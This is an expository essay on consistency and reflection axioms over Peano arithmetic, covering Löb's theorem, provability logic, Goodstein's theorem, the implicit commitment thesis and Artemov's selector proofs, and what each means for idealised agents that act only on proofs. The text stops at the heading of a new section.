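# Stronger consistency and reflection axioms for agents that act on proofs

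## Agents that act on proofs, and what their theory cannot prove

A consistency axiom, added to a formal theory of arithmetic, states that the theory proves no contradiction. A reflection axiom is stronger and states that what the theory proves is true. Kurt Gödel found in 1931 that a consistent theory of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Logicians have since studied what one gains by adding the theory's consistency as an axiom, then adding the consistency of the enlarged theory, and so on. These axioms also matter in agent foundations, the mathematical study of decision-making agents. Some of these agents act only on what they can prove in a fixed formal theory, so they cannot act on a truth that the theory cannot prove.

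The simplest agent of this kind has one action, one goal and a list of axioms. It searches all the proofs its axioms allow and acts if it finds a proof of "if the agent acts, it reaches the goal". Otherwise it does nothing. (An agent with many actions and outcomes, such as modal UDT, repeats this search for each pair of action and outcome.) Suppose the action is to flip a switch, which works if and only if a program that runs forever, listing the theorems of ordinary arithmetic, never prints a contradiction. Arithmetic is consistent, so the switch works and the agent ought to flip it. But an agent whose axioms are those of ordinary arithmetic does not flip it.

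Nobody could build this agent, since no computer can finish searching through infinitely many proofs. The agent is interesting because of self-reference. An agent that reasons about the world must also reason about its own action, which is part of that world. In *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of an introduction to the subject, Patrick LaVictoire explains that the institute's papers so often cite a 1955 theorem by Martin Löb because it illustrates what happens "when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe".

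Unlimited proof search also makes the mathematics manageable. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study programs that read one another's source code. They replace the programs with formulas of arithmetic because direct proofs about such programs depend on delicate bounds on proof length. They defend the switch by noting that Löb's theorem has versions for proofs of bounded length, so with suitable parameters their results carry over to programs that halt. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) works out such a version for agents with limited resources. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still uses the unbounded form to show that two copies of a proof-searching program cooperate.

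The set-up is artificial, as Barasz and colleagues admit. They note that it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and that even the bounded versions might need intractably long computations. They claim only to have shown that a certain kind of decision-making is possible, not that it is practical. The idealisation is useful for studying axioms, though, because an agent with unlimited time fails to prove a statement only when its axioms do not imply it, whereas a real program may also run out of time.

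### Peano arithmetic and its provability sentence

The usual base theory is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its sentences are about the natural numbers and use 0, 1, addition, multiplication and order. Its axioms are a short list of basic laws, such as x + 0 = x, and an induction axiom for every formula φ: if φ holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then φ holds of every number. The notation PA ⊢ φ means that PA proves φ.

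PA's formulas are only about numbers, but logicians assign a code number to each formula and each proof. One can then check by calculation whether a number p codes a PA proof of a given formula, and a formula of arithmetic can express this relation. The sentence □φ abbreviates "some number codes a PA proof of φ". The consistency statement Con(PA) is ¬□⊥, where ⊥ is a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1.

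□φ is a Σ1 sentence, which states that some number passes a test that a finite calculation can carry out. Con(PA) is a Π1 sentence, which states that no number passes such a test. PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, because one can write out the calculation that checks the number as a proof in PA. No single calculation confirms a true Π1 sentence, because there are infinitely many numbers to rule out. PA proves many of these sentences by induction, but not all. For an agent working in PA, there is therefore a proof that a program halts whenever it does, but there may be no proof that a program runs forever, and the switch depends on a program that runs forever.

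A theory is sound if all its theorems are true of the ordinary natural numbers. It is Σ1-sound if at least its Σ1 theorems are true, so that whenever it proves that a search succeeds, the search does succeed. Σ1-soundness implies consistency, since an inconsistent theory proves everything, including false claims that searches succeed. But a consistent theory can still prove that a search succeeds when it doesn't. If an agent acts on proofs, soundness ensures that the results it proves actually occur. Barasz and colleagues assume that PA is sound when they conclude that no opponent can exploit their agents, because a proof that the opponent cooperates is useful only if the opponent then cooperates.

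Mathematicians can prove that PA is sound, but only by using a stronger theory. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of PA's Σ1-soundness in Lean, a proof-checking language whose logic is much stronger than PA. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences, so no single sentence of arithmetic can express PA's full soundness. This is why reflection principles come as infinite families of axioms.

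We can also picture what PA leaves open by looking at its models, the structures in which its axioms hold. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, … form the standard model. There are also nonstandard models, which contain these numbers and other elements larger than all of them. PA proves exactly the sentences that hold in all its models, so if PA does not prove Con(PA), then Con(PA) is false in some model. In that model, some element satisfies the formula "p codes a proof of 0 = 1", but the element is nonstandard and corresponds to no actual proof. Axioms written in the language of PA cannot exclude every nonstandard model, but adding Con(PA) excludes those with such an element.

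### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to any theory T that contains a modest amount of induction and whose axioms a program can recognise. If T is consistent, it does not prove Con(T). If T is also Σ1-sound, it does not prove ¬Con(T) either, because ¬Con(T) is the false claim that a search for a contradiction in T succeeds, and a Σ1-sound theory proves no false claims of that kind. Saitou and Noguchi checked both results in Lean, working entirely within arithmetic. They say earlier computer proofs either assumed some of the steps or replaced arithmetic with a theory of finite sets.

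Barasz and colleagues give a small example in which the gap affects an agent. DefectBot is a program that refuses to cooperate with anyone, and PA proves that it refuses. But PA does not prove that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, because such a proof would make PA inconsistent, so its absence amounts to Con(PA). PA+1, the theory obtained by adding Con(PA) to PA, does prove it. An agent that must prove this fact before it moves can do so in PA+1 but not in PA.

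Löb's theorem grew out of Leon Henkin's 1952 question about what follows if a sentence asserts its own provability. The theorem also applies to sentences other than Henkin's.

**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □A → A, then PA ⊢ A.

For every A, the implication □A → A is true, because PA is sound. One might expect PA to prove all these implications. By Löb's theorem it proves only the trivial ones, in which A is already a theorem. The proof, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives it, rests on three properties of □, known as the derivability conditions:

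- D1: if PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A.
- D2: PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: PA ⊢ □A → □□A.

It also uses the diagonal lemma. For any property that PA can express, this lemma lets us construct a sentence equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. Here we use it to construct a sentence B equivalent to "if B is provable, then A".

1. PA ⊢ □A → A. This is the assumption.
2. PA ⊢ B ↔ (□B → A), by the diagonal lemma.
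3. PA ⊢ □B → □(□B → A), from line 2 by D1 and D2.
4. PA ⊢ □B → (□□B → □A), from line 3 by D2.
5. PA ⊢ □B → □□B, by D3.
6. PA ⊢ □B → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. PA ⊢ □B → A, from lines 6 and 1.
8. PA ⊢ B, because line 7 is the right-hand side of line 2.
9. PA ⊢ □B, from line 8 by D1.
10. PA ⊢ A, from lines 7 and 9.

The assumption enters only at line 7, where it turns "A is provable" into A.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem by substituting ⊥ for A. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is Con(PA). If PA proved it, Löb's theorem would give PA ⊢ ⊥, and PA would be inconsistent. PA also proves the formalized version of Löb's theorem, □(□A → A) → □A. nLab's *Löb's theorem* substitutes ⊥ for A in this version to show that PA proves "if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove its own consistency". An agent working in PA can therefore prove this limitation,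 given consistency, but doing so does not help it prove Con(PA).

Löb's theorem generalizes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem by showing that PA cannot prove "if PA proves S, then S is true" for any sentence S that it does not already prove. An agent needs such implications when deciding whether to trust its own later proofs or those of a successor, and the resulting difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle.

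### Provability logic and the method of ranks

Arguments like the ten lines above use only logical connectives and the derivability conditions. Provability logic, called GL after Gödel and Löb, keeps these and omits the details of the coding. Its formulas are built from variables, connectives and □. Its axioms are the propositional tautologies, D2 in the form □(A → B) → (□A → □B), and Löb's principle □(□A → A) → □A. Its rules allow inferring B from A and A → B, and □A from A when A is a theorem. D3 can be derived from these axioms and rules.

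Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence that results from replacing the formula's variables with arithmetical sentences. GL is decidable, so a program can decide the part of what PA proves that concerns provability alone, although no program can decide in general what PA proves. *A primer on provability logic*, written for researchers who study these agents, recommends GL for this reason among others, and Barasz and colleagues used a computer program to check the results in their paper.

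For formulas without variables, built only from □, ⊥ and connectives, the decision takes a few lines by hand. The logic has a semantics of possible worlds, in which □A is true at a world if A is true at every world accessible from it. For GL it is enough to consider finite collections of worlds where accessibility is transitive and no world has access to itself. The rank of a world, in the definition that Saitou and Noguchi use, is the length of the longest chain of accessible worlds starting from it. Icard and Joosten (2020), in *Provability and interpretability logics with restricted realizations*, recall the fact that makes ranks useful: whether a variable-free formula is true at a world depends only on the world's rank. One can therefore forget the worlds and keep the numbers 0, 1, 2, …, with one rule for the box:

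□φ holds at rank r when φ holds at every rank lower than r.

⊥ holds at no rank, and connectives work as usual at each rank. Nothing lies below rank 0, so every boxed formula holds there, even □⊥. □⊥ fails at rank 1 and above, because ⊥ fails at rank 0. So □□⊥ holds at ranks 0 and 1 and fails at every higher rank. In general, □ⁿ⊥, with n boxes, holds exactly at the ranks below n. PA proves a variable-free sentence if and only if the sentence holds at every rank.

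Provability in PA plus a new axiom φ can be expressed as provability in PA alone. By the deduction theorem, PA plus φ proves ψ exactly when PA proves φ → ψ, so "ψ is provable in PA plus φ" becomes □(φ → ψ). With several new axioms, φ is their conjunction.

PA+n is PA plus the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥. The statement that PA+n is inconsistent is □(¬□ⁿ⊥ → ⊥). The formula in brackets is equivalent to □ⁿ⊥, so the whole statement is equivalent to □ⁿ⁺¹⊥. The axiom of PA+(n+1) is therefore equivalent to the statement that PA+n is consistent, which is how Barasz and colleagues define these theories. The axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ holds only at rank n and above, so PA+n proves a variable-free sentence if and only if the sentence holds at every rank from n up.

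| Sentence | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 and up | Weakest PA+n that proves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬□⊥ | false | true | true | true | PA+1 |
| □¬□⊥ → □⊥ | true | true | true | true | PA |
| □□⊥ → □⊥ | true | false | true | true | PA+2 |

The top row is Gödel's second theorem again. Con(PA) fails at rank 0, so PA does not prove it. The middle row is the version of the theorem that PA proves, which says that if PA proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent. At rank 0, □¬□⊥ and □⊥ both hold, so the implication is true. From rank 1 on, the premise □¬□⊥ fails because ¬□⊥ is false at rank 0, so the implication is still true.

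The bottom row, which is less expected, is the instance of □A → A in which A is □⊥. It says that if PA proves that PA is inconsistent, then PA is inconsistent. It fails at rank 1, where □□⊥ holds but □⊥ does not. Proving this one case of "what PA proves is true" requires PA+2, because adding Con(PA) is not enough.

Each row settles on a value and keeps it, as does every sentence built from □ and ⊥. *On the share of closed IL formulas which are also in GL* (2013) recalls the normal form behind this: every variable-free formula of GL is equivalent to a combination, by "and", "or" and "not", of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on. Each of these is false from some rank on, so a finite combination of them can change value only finitely often. The value it settles on is its true value, because PA is sound and so each □ⁿ⊥ is false in the standard numbers, as it is at high ranks. Any true sentence built from □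 and ⊥ therefore has a proof in PA+n for some n. Ranks don't guarantee this for sentences with other arithmetical content, such as an open conjecture about primes.

The method also works for an agent whose decision depends on proofs about that same decision. Let F stand for "the agent flips the switch" and G for "it reaches the goal". The agent flips if PA proves that flipping brings the goal, so F is equivalent to □(F → G). The switch works if PA is consistent, so G is equivalent to F ∧ ¬□⊥. The definition of F mentions F only inside a box, so its value at each rank depends only on lower ranks. (Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved in 1975 that a self-referential definition of this kind always has a solution free of self-reference, unique up to provable equivalence.) At rank 0, F is true, like everything equivalent to a boxed formula. G is false there because ¬□⊥ is false, so F → G is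 false too. At any higher rank, □(F → G) is true only if F → G is true at every lower rank, including rank 0, so F is false. F therefore settles on false, and the agent does not flip the switch even though it works.

Suppose the agent searches for proofs in PA+1 instead. F becomes equivalent to □(¬□⊥ → (F → G)). Since G means that F and ¬□⊥ both hold, the formula inside the box holds at every rank. So F is true at every rank, the agent flips the switch, and it reaches the goal because PA is consistent. The one added axiom made the difference, but nothing in PA justifies choosing it. PA does not prove Con(PA), so PA plus ¬Con(PA) is also consistent, and an agent that adopted that theory would act on proofs of false sentences. What does an agent gain, and what does it risk, by adopting as axioms the sentences its theory cannot prove?

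## Consistency statements and reflection principles compared

An agent that wants to go beyond PA can choose among several axioms. Frittaion (2024), in *Iterating reflection over intuitionistic arithmetic*, gives the usual definitions for a theory T whose theorems a program can list:

- Consistency, Con(T), is the single sentence ¬□_T⊥.
- Local reflection has an axiom □_Tφ → φ for every sentence φ.
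- Uniform reflection has an axiom ∀x(□_Tφ(x) → φ(x)) for every formula φ(x) about a number x.

In a uniform axiom, □_Tφ(x) means that T proves the sentence formed by putting the numeral for x into φ. A uniform axiom therefore covers every one of the sentences φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, while a local axiom covers only one sentence.

One can also restrict uniform reflection to a class of formulas. Π1 and Σ1 are the lowest classes in a hierarchy that classifies formulas by how often "for every" and "there is" alternate. A Π2 sentence states that for every number some search succeeds, a Σ2 sentence states that some number has a Π1 property, and higher classes add further alternations. Tarski's theorem rules out a formula that defines truth for all of arithmetic, but PA has one for each class separately. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, call such a formula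 a partial truth definition. Using it, a single sentence can express that every theorem of T in the class is true. Full uniform reflection remains an infinite list of axioms.

### Consistency as reflection for Π1 sentences

If T extends PA, then Con(T) is equivalent over PA to Π1 reflection, the principle that every Π1 theorem of T is true, although Con(T) looks much weaker. Suppose T proves a false Π1 sentence. Then T proves that no number passes a certain test, although some number n does pass it. PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, so T also proves that some number passes and is therefore inconsistent. PA can carry out this argument, so PA plus Con(T) proves that every Π1 theorem of T is true. Conversely, 0 = 1 is a Π1 sentence, and reflection for 0 = 1 is Con(T).

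The equivalence matters for agents whose goal is that something never happens. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, uses the goal "do not destroy the world" as an example. If a bounded calculation can determine whether the world still exists at time t, the goal is a Π1 sentence. An agent that can prove another agent's theory consistent may then rely on the other agent's proofs about the goal.

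Consistency gives no such protection against false Σ1 theorems, as the consistent theory PA plus ¬Con(PA) shows.

### The order of strength

A short argument separates most of these principles. *A classification of incompleteness statements* (Towsner and Walsh, 2025) gives it for a richer language than that of PA, but it also works in PA. Let π be a Π1 sentence and suppose that PA + π proves reflection for Σ1 sentences. Since ¬π is Σ1, PA + π proves □¬π → ¬π. It also proves π, so it proves ¬□¬π, which states that PA does not refute π, or equivalently that PA + π is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, PA + π is therefore inconsistent.

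So no consistent Π1 axiom yields Σ1 reflection. Con(PA) is a Π1 axiom, as is the consistency statement of any stronger theory in the sequence. The same argument shows that, for every n, no consistent Πn axiom yields reflection for Σn sentences.

Local reflection is stronger than any finite number of consistency statements. The sentence □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥ is a local reflection axiom, with □ⁿ⊥ for φ. Chaining these axioms derives ⊥ from □ⁿ⊥, so PA with local reflection proves ¬□ⁿ⊥, the axiom of PA+n, for every n. No PA+n proves all of local reflection. PA+n does not prove □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥, because □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ holds at rank n and □ⁿ⊥ does not.

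Local reflection still adds little, in the sense that each of its axioms follows from PA and at most one true Π1 sentence. If PA proves a sentence φ, it also proves □φ → φ. If PA does not prove φ, then ¬□φ is a true Π1 sentence, and it implies □φ → φ.

Uniform reflection is different even when restricted to Σ1 formulas. In that form it is a single sentence. If it followed from PA and true Π1 sentences, it would follow from PA and just one such sentence, because a proof uses only finitely many and PA can combine them into one. The argument from Towsner and Walsh rules this out. So local reflection does not prove uniform Σ1 reflection, although full uniform reflection proves local reflection, since x need not occur in φ(x).

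Above this point, each reflection principle is strictly stronger than the one below. Uniform reflection for Σ1 formulas already gives reflection for Π2 sentences. If T proves ∀xσ(x), where σ is Σ1, then it proves each σ(n), so each σ(n) is true, and so is ∀xσ(x). In general, reflection for Σn is equivalent to reflection for Πn+1. Reflection for Πn is itself a Πn sentence, so it does not yield reflection for Σn.

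Gadsby (2025, *Properties of Selector Proofs*) recalls that, for a sound theory T, reflection for Πn+1 amounts to the claim that T remains consistent after one adds any true Πn sentence. For n = 0 this is ordinary consistency. For n = 1 logicians call it 1-consistency, which is the same as uniform Σ1 reflection.

| Added to PA | Number of axioms | What it still does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Con(PA), or Π1 reflection | one | □□⊥ → □⊥ |
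| Local reflection | one for each sentence | uniform Σ1 reflection |
| Uniform Σ1 reflection, or 1-consistency | one | local reflection for some Σ2 sentence |
| Full uniform reflection | one for each formula | the consistency of PA with these axioms added |

Thus neither local reflection nor uniform Σ1 reflection implies the other. Uniform Σ1 reflection is equivalent to a Π2 sentence, and PA with that sentence added does not prove the local reflection axiom for that sentence's negation.

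"PA+1" and "reflection principle" each have more than one meaning in the literature. Barasz and colleagues use "PA+1" for PA plus Con(PA), but some papers about agents use it for PA plus a scheme stating that PA is sound. These theories differ, since the scheme proves □□⊥ → □⊥ and Con(PA) does not. In set theory, "reflection principle" usually means that whatever holds of the whole universe of sets already holds in some set-sized part of it, a statement that does not involve provability.

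### The Goodstein sequences

The sentences that separate these principles so far are about provability itself. Reuben Goodstein's theorem of 1944 supplies an example about ordinary numbers.

A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written in base 2, with its exponents, and any exponents of those exponents, also written in base 2. The first step changes every 2 to a 3 and subtracts 1. The second step writes the result in base 3 in the same way, changes every 3 to a 4 and subtracts 1, and later steps continue the pattern. From 3, the sequence runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. From 4, which is 2², the next value is 3³ − 1 = 26, followed by 41, 60 and 83. This sequence eventually reaches 0, but Kirby and Paris (1982) calculated that the number of steps has more than 121 million digits.

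Goodstein proved that every such sequence ends. The proof uses ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2, … comes ω, then ω + 1, and much later ω², ω^ω and higher towers. The first ordinal beyond all finite towers of ω is ε₀. The proof assigns an ordinal to each term of the sequence by replacing the current base with ω. The terms 4, 26, 41 and 60 become ω^ω, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 and ω²·2 + ω·2. Changing the base leaves the ordinal unchanged, but subtracting 1 lowers it. A descending sequence of ordinals cannot go on forever, so the sequence reaches 0.

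Gerhard Gentzen showed that PA proves transfinite induction up to any fixed ordinal below ε₀, but not up to ε₀ itself. The ordinals for any single Goodstein sequence all lie below some fixed tower of ω's, so PA proves that the sequence ends. Gadsby formalizes Gentzen's construction to show that PA also proves ∀x□G(x), where G(x) is the statement that the sequence starting at x reaches 0. In other words, PA proves that for every starting number there is a PA proof that the sequence ends.

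Proving ∀x□G(x) in PA takes this work because the simpler argument would be circular there. That argument says that G(n) is a true Σ1 sentence for each n, so a long enough calculation proves it, which assumes that all the sequences end.

Kirby and Paris first showed that PA does not prove ∀xG(x). The argument in *Goodstein revisited* (2014) uses ordinals. PA proves that if every Goodstein sequence ends, then no primitive recursive sequence of ordinals below ε₀ descends forever. (A function is primitive recursive if a program can compute it using only loops whose length is fixed before they start.) *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) recalls a theorem that the absence of such descending sequences is equivalent to the 1-consistency of PA. So Goodstein's theorem implies uniform Σ1 reflection for PA, which PA cannot prove.

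In the opposite direction, one step of uniform reflection closes the gap:

1. PA ⊢ ∀x□G(x).
2. Uniform reflection supplies ∀x(□G(x) → G(x)).
3. Therefore ∀xG(x).

Over PA, Goodstein's theorem and uniform Σ1 reflection are equivalent. No true Π1 axiom added to PA proves uniform Σ1 reflection, so none proves Goodstein's theorem. Adding consistency statements repeatedly, however many times, therefore never proves it. Frittaion restates Solomon Feferman's 1962 theorem that iterating consistency along the ordinals proves exactly the sentences that follow from PA and the true Π1 sentences. Iterating local reflection proves the same sentences.

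Suppose that a switch works if and only if every Goodstein sequence ends. An agent that reasons in PA+1 or PA+1000 does not flip it. For any particular starting number, either agent can prove that the sequence ends. Each can also prove that it has such a proof for every starting number. An agent with uniform reflection for PA among its axioms does flip the switch.

### Weaver's complaint

The agents without reflection seem to behave unreasonably, and the mathematician Nik Weaver explains why in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). Weaver considers a machine that reasons in a theory S and may take a certain action once it has proved a certain sentence. Most of his examples come from earlier work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff.

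Suppose the machine builds an assistant that also reasons in S, and the assistant reports a proof of the required sentence A. The machine now knows □_SA but cannot infer A, so it has to check the proof line by line, even though it knows how the check will turn out. In MIRI's interview *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (2014), Weaver describes the same situation with a spaceship. A program has confirmed that there is a proof the ship will not blow up, but the builder still does not know that it won't.

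A machine that has proved □_SA but not A can still act if a proof of □_SA permits whatever a proof of A permits. This rule does not help when the condition for acting is a universal statement ∀nA(n) and the machine has proved only ∀n□_SA(n), as with Goodstein's theorem. Checking more proofs does not help either, because there may be no proof of ∀nA(n) to check. Weaver holds that a rational machine should still be able to act in such cases.

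However, no consistent theory S that contains PA can always infer ∀nA(n) from ∀n□_SA(n). Let A(n) state that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S. Reasoning in S, take any n. If n does not code such a proof, S can prove A(n) by calculation. If n does code one, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). So S proves ∀n□_SA(n). If S could then infer ∀nA(n), it would prove Con(S), and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent. Uniform reflection for PA avoids this problem because it covers only proofs in PA. The theory formed by adding it to PA still cannot always make the inference for its own proofs.

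Weaver's remedy changes what the machine may act on. The new theory has a predicate for "assertible", meaning that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. Every true sentence is assertible, and if each A(n) is assertible then so is ∀nA(n), but the theory does not allow inferring A from the assertibility of A. The axioms for the predicate use intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every sentence is either true or false. The theory proves that all its theorems are assertible, and that its own consistency is too. A machine allowed to act on assertible sentences could act on Goodstein's theorem without having proved it.

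Weaver shows that if the arithmetical axioms are true, the theory never proves a false sentence of arithmetic assertible. If the arithmetical axioms are instead PA plus ¬Con(PA), the theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. An agent using the theory cannot determine from its own proofs which case it is in, so someone else has to justify the truth of the arithmetical axioms.

### What entitles a reasoner to the new axiom?

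Since PA does not prove the reflection axioms, a reasoner who adopts them needs some other reason. The usual answer is that accepting PA already provides one. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, traces this idea to Alan Turing's view that someone who endorses the axioms of a theory T can extend them in a principled way by adding the statement that T is consistent. Feferman replaced consistency with reflection axioms, which he thought of as expressing trust in the axioms one already has. Philosophers now call this the implicit commitment thesis, which holds that anyone who accepts a theory T is thereby committed to T's soundness, even if T does not prove it.

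A simple argument for the thesis has three premises. First, someone who accepts T regards its axioms as true. Second, the rules of logic preserve truth. Third, if all the axioms have a property and the rules preserve it, then every theorem has it. It follows that all the theorems of T are true.

The third premise is the problem, because it applies induction on the length of proofs to the property of being true, which T's language cannot express. Someone who accepts PA has accepted induction for the formulas of arithmetic, but it's not obvious that they have also accepted it for a notion of truth that those formulas cannot express.

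In *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023), Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai give a different argument, which does not mention truth and uses two principles, invariance and reflection. According to invariance, a person's commitments do not depend on how the axioms are listed. If a weak background theory can prove that one theory includes another, anyone who accepts the larger theory has all the commitments of the smaller. Reflection applies only to axioms. If the background theory can prove that every numerical instance φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), … is an axiom of a theory, anyone who accepts that theory is committed to ∀xφ(x).

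These premises imply uniform reflection. For any particular number n, PA proves "if n codes a PA proof of φ, then φ". If n codes such a proof, φ is a theorem; if it doesn't, a calculation refutes the "if" part. Adding all these implications to PA as axioms leaves its theorems unchanged, so by invariance the commitments are unchanged too. Now every instance of "if y codes a proof of φ(x), then φ(x)" is an axiom, for all numbers x and y. By the reflection premise, the person is committed to the general statement, which is uniform reflection.

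Someone who wants to accept PA and nothing stronger can identify the reflection premise as the point where the argument goes beyond PA. Invariance only rearranges theorems, but the reflection premise moves from infinitely many instances to one universal sentence, which is the step that was missing in the Goodstein example. Anyone who doubts this step will not find the premise minimal, though it will be hard to deny for someone who agrees with Weaver that any rational reasoner should take the step.

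Walter Dean argues that someone can accept a theory for reasons that don't extend to anything stronger, and so need not accept its reflection principles. A finitist may accept primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak theory with no unbounded quantifiers, because it seems to capture all reasoning about finite objects that does not presuppose an infinite totality. But Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy proved that uniform reflection for this theory yields the full induction of PA. If accepting a theory committed one to its uniform reflection principle, the finitist would be committed to PA, which goes beyond what finitists consider justified. The finitist can coherently stop at the weaker theory, because declining to assert Con(T) is different from denying it, and only denying it is in tension with accepting T.

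Nicolai and Mario Piazza take an intermediate view. They argue that everyone who accepts a theory takes on a fixed core of commitments, such as the claim that the theory's axioms are true. Whether a person is also committed to reflection principles depends on why they accepted the theory. On this view, a finitist may decline to accept reflection principles, while someone who accepts PA because it describes the natural numbers may have no good reason to decline.

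Leon Horsten defends the step to reflection without claiming to derive it. He draws on Tyler Burge's notion of epistemic entitlement, a warrant a person can have without being able to argue for it. People rely on their own proofs in this way before they consider whether their axioms are sound. Horsten argues that reflecting on this reliance can give them a warranted belief in new principles, even though they have no justification for those principles from anything more basic.

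This last position seems the easiest to reconcile with Löb's theorem, which rules out arguing for a theory's soundness from inside it. It is limited because every version of the thesis starts from acceptance of T, and if T proves a false sentence, the reflection axiom for that sentence is false too. For an agent that searches for proofs, the designer has to judge whether the starting theory deserves trust.

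### Artemov's argument that PA can prove its own consistency

In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) rejects the assumption, made in the discussion so far, that PA needs a new axiom to prove its own consistency. He accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that the formula Con(PA) expresses what David Hilbert, who first asked for consistency proofs, meant by consistency. The argument goes back to *The Provability of Consistency* (2019).

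On this reading, consistency for Hilbert means that no actual finite sequence of formulas is a derivation of a contradiction. Each actual derivation has an ordinary number as its code. But the quantifier in Con(PA) covers every element of any given model, including nonstandard elements that code no derivation. Artemov concludes that Con(PA) is strictly stronger than consistency, and that one should represent consistency by a scheme, the infinite list of sentences "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. PA proves every sentence on this list.

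To prove a whole scheme, rather than each of its sentences separately, Artemov requires what he calls a selector proof, which has two parts. The selector is a computable function s that takes a number n and returns a PA proof of the nth sentence. The verifier is a finite proof in PA that s does this for every n. Artemov (2024) gives a selector proof of PA's consistency in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*.

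Given a derivation, the selector finds the most complex formula in it and picks a partial truth definition that covers formulas of that complexity. PA then proves, line by line, that every formula in the derivation is true by this definition. The sentence 0 = 1 is not true by it, so the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. A longer derivation may need a stronger truth definition and more of PA's induction axioms, but there is always a truth definition that suffices.

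This dependence on the derivation explains why the proof does not contradict Gödel's theorem. If the selector used only a fixed finite set of PA's axioms, the proof would yield an ordinary proof of Con(PA) in PA, because PA proves uniform reflection for each of its finite fragments. In *Two Models of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) therefore reads Gödel's theorem as excluding only proofs of consistency within a finite fragment.

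One reply is that a selector proof of consistency is too easy to get. Weaver's argument that S proves ∀n□_SA(n) already supplies one, by testing whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1 and, if it does, using the contradiction to prove that it does not. Artemov calls such selectors "gerrymandered" and excludes them. He requires a convincing informal proof of consistency first, and then a formalization confirming that the proof used only the axioms of PA. The proof by partial truth definitions meets this requirement, but Weaver's selector does not. Artemov accepts that this brings in an informal judgement, but answers that everyone makes such judgements, including logicians when they decide that Con(PA) expresses consistency and that certain contrived formulas provable in PA do not.

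He answers the worry about circularity in the same way. The worry is that an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency, so a consistency proof inside the theory might seem worthless. He replies that the informal proof has to convince on its own, and that formalizing it only checks what it assumes. This answer is fair as far as it goes, but it means that the confidence comes from the informal proof, and a person who doubts PA's induction axioms will doubt that proof too.

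Gadsby takes no side on the philosophical question, but gives a result that shows exactly how strong these proofs are. Let F(x) be a property that a finite calculation can check. Then PA has a selector proof of the scheme F(0), F(1), F(2), … if and only if it proves Con(PA) → ∀xF(x). For the consistency of PA itself, this condition is Con(PA) → Con(PA), which is trivial. For the consistency of PA+1, PA would have to prove Con(PA) → Con(PA+1). PA+1 would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire each noticed this limit in 2019. However, PA does have selector proofs of consistency for some theories slightly stronger than itself.

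A selector proof establishes that a theory is consistent if PA is. For this kind of property, it gives assurance only to people who already accept Con(PA). Unsound theories can also have selector proofs of their own consistency. PA plus ¬Con(PA) has one, even though it also proves the formula stating that it is inconsistent.

Writing consistency as a scheme makes it provable only if the scheme breaks up the quantifier over proofs. Kurahashi (2025), in *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem*, studies a scheme with one sentence for each formula φ, stating that if φ is provable then ¬φ is not. PA does not prove this scheme for the usual provability formula. If φ is a theorem of PA, the sentence for φ amounts to Con(PA), because it covers all possible proofs of ¬φ. Each of Artemov's sentences concerns a single candidate proof, so a calculation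 can settle it.

One can dispute the claim that Con(PA) means something other than consistency. Mathematicians normally read arithmetic as being about the ordinary numbers, and on that reading Con(PA) is true exactly when no derivation of a contradiction in PA exists. The nonstandard models show why PA fails to prove Con(PA), but they need not change what it means. Artemov replies that no formula of PA picks out the ordinary numbers, so we cannot rely on that reading when asking what PA can prove.

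Much of this dispute makes no difference to an agent that acts on proofs. The agent needs Con(PA) as a single formula to flip the switch that works if PA is consistent. A selector proof provides ∀x□A(x), where A(x) means that x does not code a proof of 0 = 1, and the agent cannot derive ∀xA(x) from this. Artemov grants that a machine cannot add Con(T) without changing its axioms, but he suggests that selector proofs remove a supposed barrier to AI that verifies itself. Selector proofs could help an agent that acts on proofs only if its designers let it act on ∀x□A(x) directly, as Weaver proposed. The designers would then be relying on the same trust in PA that a reflection axiom expresses.

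## Repeating the step along the ordinals

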